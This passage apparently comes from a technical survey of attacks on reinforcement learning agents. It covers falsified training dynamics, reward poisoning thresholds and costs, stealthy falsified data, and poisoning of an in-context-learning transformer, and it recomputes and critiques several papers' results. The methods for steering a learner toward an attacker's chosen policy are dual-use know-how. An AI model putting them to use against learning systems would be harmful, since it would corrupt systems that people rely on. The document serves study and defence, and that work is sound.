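Lu and colleagues published an attack in October 2025 that directly limits how much the victim can know. The true dynamics $X$ come from a finite list with a known prior. Before training starts, the attacker draws a false kernel $Y$ with probability $P(Y\mid X)$. The victim sees the dynamics of $Y$ throughout training, then acts in the real environment, where $X$ applies. The victim knows the probabilities $P(Y\mid X)$ but not which kernel the attacker drew.

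In the motivating military example, one side sends drones to find out whether the other has a strong air defence. The other side tosses a coin to decide whether the drones will meet any defence, and borrows a system if it needs one and has none. If a strong defence was as likely as not before the probes, it is still as likely as not afterwards, whatever the drones met.

*Mutual information* measures how much the victim can learn about $X$ from $Y$:

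$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing $Y$. The difference between them is the expected information gain that Caron and colleagues used as an exploration bonus. Two equally likely kernels have an entropy of 1 bit. If the attacker shows the wrong one with probability 0.1, the victim gets 0.53 bits of information, falling to 0.19 bits at 0.25 and none at 0.5. If the attacker always shows the wrong one, the victim gets the full bit again.

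The attacker chooses $P(Y\mid X)$ to minimise the mutual information while keeping the average cost of falsification within a budget. This has the form of a problem in rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits are needed to describe something within a given error.

In one test, presenting kernel 1 as kernel 2 uses 1.5 units of the attacker's budget, and the reverse uses 2. Tossing a fair coin to choose which kernel to show uses 0.875 on average, while always showing kernel 2 uses only 0.75 and hides the true kernel just as well. The attack therefore doesn't have to be random, as long as it gives the victim the same evidence whichever kernel is true. Lu and colleagues found that regret stopped rising at a budget of about 0.71 when the attacker maximised regret directly, and 0.73 when it minimised information. Both are slightly below 0.75, probably because the victim starts to ignore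 the evidence just before it becomes completely useless.

### From missing information to regret

Lu and colleagues translate missing information into lost return by assuming that each kernel has its own optimal policy and that any other policy loses more than $\varepsilon$ from at least one starting state. They measure regret against the informed optimum, from the starting state where the victim loses most.

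The victim's final policy implies a guess about the kernel. If the policy is optimal for some kernel on the list, that kernel is the guess. A wrong guess means that the policy isn't optimal for the true kernel, so it loses more than $\varepsilon$. The guess is wrong at least as often as the best possible guess from $Y$, whose error probability is $P_e$. The regret $R$ therefore satisfies

$$R\ge\varepsilon P_e .$$

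Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit on $P_e$. In the form that Lu and colleagues use, with $|\Omega|$ kernels on the list,

$$H(P_e)+P_e\log_2|\Omega|\ge H(X)-I(X;Y),$$

where $H(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$. For two equally likely kernels and no information, this becomes $H(P_e)+P_e\ge1$, which guarantees an error probability of only about 0.23. The true figure is 0.5, since the victim can do no better than toss a coin. A tighter form of the inequality has $\log_2(|\Omega|-1)$ in place of $\log_2|\Omega|$. That term is zero for two kernels, which leaves $H(P_e)\ge1$ and gives exactly 0.5.

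### The three-state example, recomputed

Their main numerical example has three states in a ring, numbered 0 to 2, and three actions called "left", "right" and "stay". Under kernel 1, the actions do what their names suggest. Under kernel 2, "left" moves the agent right, "right" keeps it in place, and "stay" moves it left. Under both kernels, the best policy is to reach state 2 and remain there for a reward of 0.95 per step. The discount factor is 0.9, the kernels are equally likely, and the attack removes all information about which kernel is true.

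Lu and colleagues report a regret of 3.84, or 44.3% of the 8.658 they give as the value without an attack. But collecting 0.95 forever is worth $0.95/(1-0.9)=9.5$, so their evaluation must have stopped before it converged. With exact values, the policy they name as the victim's best loses 4.29, or 45% of 9.5. The optimal policy for kernel 1 loses slightly less, so the policy they name isn't quite the best fixed policy.

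| Victim | Loss under kernel 1 | Loss under kernel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy named in the paper | 0.85 | 7.74 | 4.29 |
| Optimal policy for kernel 1 | 0 | 8.40 | 4.20 |
| Learner that keeps updating | 0 | 1.47 | 0.74 |

The first two victims choose a policy after training and never change it. In state 2 under kernel 2, such a victim keeps choosing "stay" and moving to state 1 without learning from it. Lu and colleagues say they don't track beliefs because the belief stays ambiguous throughout training. But the attack ends with training, and the victim's later observations are not tampered with.

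Both kernels are deterministic, and every action leads to a different state under one than under the other, so a single uncorrupted observation identifies the true kernel. A learner that starts in state 2 and tries "stay" loses nothing if kernel 1 is true. If kernel 2 is true, it earns 0.2 instead of 0.95, then 0.15 instead of 0.95 on the way back, and after that it acts optimally. Its loss under kernel 2 is $0.75+0.9\times0.80=1.47$, so its average loss over the two kernels is 0.735.

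With honest training, the victim would have known the kernel from the start and lost nothing. The unavoidable loss from the attack is therefore 0.735, about 8% of the value. The other 3.56 of the 4.29 was lost because the victim did not learn after training.

### What the lower bound covers

The regret bound is very loose in this example. The smallest loss from any other fixed policy is 0.77, so the bound guarantees a regret of at most $0.77\times0.5=0.385$, compared with an actual regret of 4.20 for the best fixed policy.

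The bound also doesn't hold for a learner that keeps updating. Suppose an agent moves between a good room and a bad room by pressing a red or a blue button. One button always leads to the good room and the other to the bad room, and each arrival in the good room earns 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a fixed policy that presses the wrong button in at least one room loses at least 5.26 from its worst starting room. If training reveals nothing about the buttons, the theorem implies a regret of at least 2.63. But an agent that tries one button and then keeps pressing whichever leads to the good room loses only 0.5 on average.

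Lu and colleagues call the attack "invincible" because no defence can recover information that the training data don't contain. They are right about the training data, but a victim can still get the information elsewhere.

The same restriction explains a result they call counterintuitive: when the kernel is random, there may be no fixed policy that is best from every state. In their two-state example, the highest average value of any fixed policy is 4.65 from one state and 5.89 from the other, and no fixed policy achieves both. A learner that updates its belief averages 8.30 and 8.82 from those states, and because its policy can depend on the hyperstate, the same rule is best from both.

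### When the attack would still be costly

Learning after training doesn't help a victim that makes only one decision, because it has no later decision in which to use what it learns. In the three-state example with a single step, a victim in state 2 loses an average of 0.375 out of a possible 0.95, or 39%. The drone example is close to this case, because the probing prepares for one large strike.

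Irreversible mistakes keep the loss high. If leaving state 2 ended the task, even the best learner would lose 4.65 of 9.5. The loss also stays high if the falsification continues after training, or if telling the kernels apart takes many observations or a test that sacrifices a lot of reward.

Noise alone may not stop an agent from working out what an attack hides. Lu and colleagues also tested tabular Q-learning on a small grid with a winning square worth 1, a losing square worth −1 and a penalty of 0.04 per move. The probability that a move goes in the intended direction is either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely, and the attack hides which. With enough room to move, an agent could identify the right value 94% of the time by watching its first five moves and going with the majority. On such a small grid, though, it might reach the losing square first. The victim in the test instead used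 whichever policy it had learned in training, and it lost more than under a deterministic attack.

Another test used Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. During training, the attacker either left the agent's readings of position, speed and angle unchanged or added a fixed offset to them. The agent used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, and it also lost reward.

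In another test, the attacker relabelled three states using one of the six possible permutations, chosen at random, and regret rose over 20 training episodes. But the attack left the rewards unchanged. Rewards were between 1.0 and 1.3 in state 0, between 2.0 and 2.3 in state 1, and between 3.0 and 3.3 in state 2, so a learner that knew the reward table could have identified the true state from any reward and undone the relabelling.

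### Attacks on a fixed policy

McMahan and colleagues study attacks on a victim that follows a fixed policy. The victim's choices are then part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its states record what has happened so far within the current step, and its actions are the permitted falsifications. This MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so standard planning methods find the most damaging attack in polynomial time.

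The attack was tested on a 10×10 grid in which the victim has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The victim earns 1 for each step on the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The best policy reaches the goal in 18 steps and earns a return of 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored corners, but the victim's route passes through one of them. False observations there reduce the return to −100, replacing the victim's actions reduces it to −160, and moving the victim to a different cell reduces it to 0.

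The losses are measured against what the same policy earns without an attack, which makes them look dramatic. But a victim that knows which corners are unmonitored can walk between them and still earn 3. All of the loss in this example is avoidable, even though it exceeds 100 under two of the attacks.

### How large false rewards have to be

In *reward poisoning*, the attacker changes only the rewards that the learner receives. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, ask how large the changes must be to make a Q-learning agent adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. If the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, it can shift any long-run value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. To reverse the order of two actions, it has to lower one value and raise the other until they meet. The agent is therefore safe in the long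 run if

$$\Delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\times\text{gap},$$

where the gap is the smallest difference in any state between the values of the best and second-best actions. They also construct an attack that works whenever $\Delta$ exceeds $\frac{1+\gamma}{2}$ times the largest gap between the best action and the attacker's preferred one. If both gaps are the same and $\gamma=0.9$, the second threshold is 19 times the first.

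Their example is a corridor of five states with a goal at one end. Moving gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the far end. From there, heading for the goal is worth 0.385, and walking into the wall once first is worth 0.247. The agent is safe if $\Delta$ is below 0.0069, and the attack is certain to be possible if $\Delta$ is above 0.132. The attack also succeeded in experiments at 0.1, so the upper threshold isn't tight.

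Zhang and colleagues count the steps in which the agent has not yet adopted the attacker's policy. A non-adaptive attack, which ignores what the agent has learned so far, took about 9,430 of 100,000 steps when it could change rewards by up to 0.2. An adaptive attack, which responds to the agent's current estimates, took about 30, but it could change rewards by up to 1, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. When changes were limited to 0.1, adaptive attacks were no faster. When both attacks could change rewards by up to 2, the time grew exponentially with the corridor's length for the non-adaptive attack and only linearly for the adaptive one.

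The thresholds apply to a learner that treats every observed reward as true and is compared with the optimal policy for the true rewards. An agent with a suitable prior could do better. For example, if it knew that every move carries the same penalty, it would have reason to distrust a higher reported reward for walking into the wall.

### How much an attack costs the attacker

A learner that keeps improving will seldom depart from what looks like the best policy. An attacker can exploit this by falsifying feedback only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less often as the learner settles on that policy. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea against any learner whose regret, measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes.

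Changing rewards alone provably doesn't always work if reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the attacker wants the learner to turn left at the start of a three-step episode. Going left earns 0.1 at each step, while going right leads to a room where the learner earns 0.9 on each of the last two steps. The attacker can report a reward of 0 for turning right, but leaves the room's rewards alone when the learner follows the target policy there. Turning right therefore still appears to earn 1.8 in total, compared with 0.3 for left.

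Changing actions alone isn't always enough either. An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can replace each unwanted action with the target one and report a reward of 0. The total cost then grows like $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can do better in general, and that false rewards alone are enough if they have no upper or lower limit.

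In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test for individual environments. They study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action. The test looks for false rewards that make the target policy better than every alternative by some margin, without changing the rewards along the target policy's path. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. If the largest possible margin is positive, an attack can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, the cost must grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The comparator is again the optimal policy for the true rewards, and a version of the test recovers the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues.

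In a one-step choice between three doses, an attacker can't make a learner settle on the middle dose if the learner assumes that reward is proportional to the dose. This is because the fitted line never puts the middle dose strictly above both others, whatever rewards the attacker reports.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such environments intrinsically robust, but part of the protection comes from the learner. A learner with a separate estimate for each dose would prefer the middle one if the attacker reported 0 for the other two. Their proof of robustness uses one standard algorithm that fits a linear model. They also applied the test to learned linear approximations of more complex environments. It distinguished easy targets from hard ones, though they caution that this result may not hold in the original environments.

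### False data that look normal

As described earlier, checking for outcomes that the learner's belief makes very unlikely can help detect a wrong prior. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) shows how false data can pass such a check. In its example, a supermarket uses 70 days of sales data to decide how much of a product to stock for a weekend. An alarm goes off if the supermarket's model predicts recent sales much worse than an alternative model does. With the true data, the supermarket should stock 136 units. An attacker who can falsify the last three weeks of data reduces this to 116 without setting off the alarm.

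The false data show weekend demand falling gradually, so the model adapts and never makes a very bad prediction. When Naveiro looked for the smallest total change to the figures that had the same effect, that change would have set off the alarm. Naveiro compares the resulting decision with the one based on clean data, and the forecaster trusts the data completely. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply a similar idea to neural-network models of the dynamics. They keep the model's prediction errors on false transitions close to its normal errors, and measure the damage by return in the true environment.

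### Learners that adapt from memory

A trained network with memory keeps learning after deployment, so false rewards can mislead it then too. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, tested a transformer trained to predict the best action from its record of past choices and rewards. Each task was a five-armed bandit lasting 500 steps. Each arm's rewards had a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

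The attacker added a fixed amount to the reward in 40% of steps, on average, and the amount differed between arms. A separate training process set these amounts to do as much damage as possible within a budget. Sasnauskas and colleagues then trained a second version of the transformer against such an attacker. The table gives total regret relative to always choosing the best arm. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

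| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this learner | Attacker trained against posterior sampling | Random false amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 27.2 |
| Posterior sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 19.1 |
| Bandit method that discards extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 17.9 |
| Transformer trained under attack | 13.0 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 45.4 |

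Most of the damage to posterior sampling is avoidable. Against the same attacker, posterior sampling has a regret of 94.3 and the transformer trained under attack has a regret of 29.8, so at least 64.5 comes from misreading the rewards. Posterior sampling averages the false rewards with the genuine ones, but a learner that knew the form of the attack could often separate them. If the attacker spread its budget evenly over the arms, each false amount would be about 1.3, more than four standard deviations. The rewards from each arm would then form two clusters, and the larger would usually be the genuine one.

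Training under attack gives the network something like a prior over observation channels, and that prior can be wrong. When the false amounts were random, the transformer trained under attack did worse than every other learner in the table. Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested a small grid with two goals, where the original transformer's reward fell from 302 to 140 under attack. The transformer trained under attack earned 266 without an attack and 241 with one. A standard method earned nearly as much under attack, 237, after practising for 100 episodes in the same environment.

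An adaptive attacker, which could respond to the learner's earlier choices, was harder to resist. When it attacked the transformer trained against fixed false amounts, regret on the bandits rose to 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37 but raised average regret without any attack from 14 to 21.
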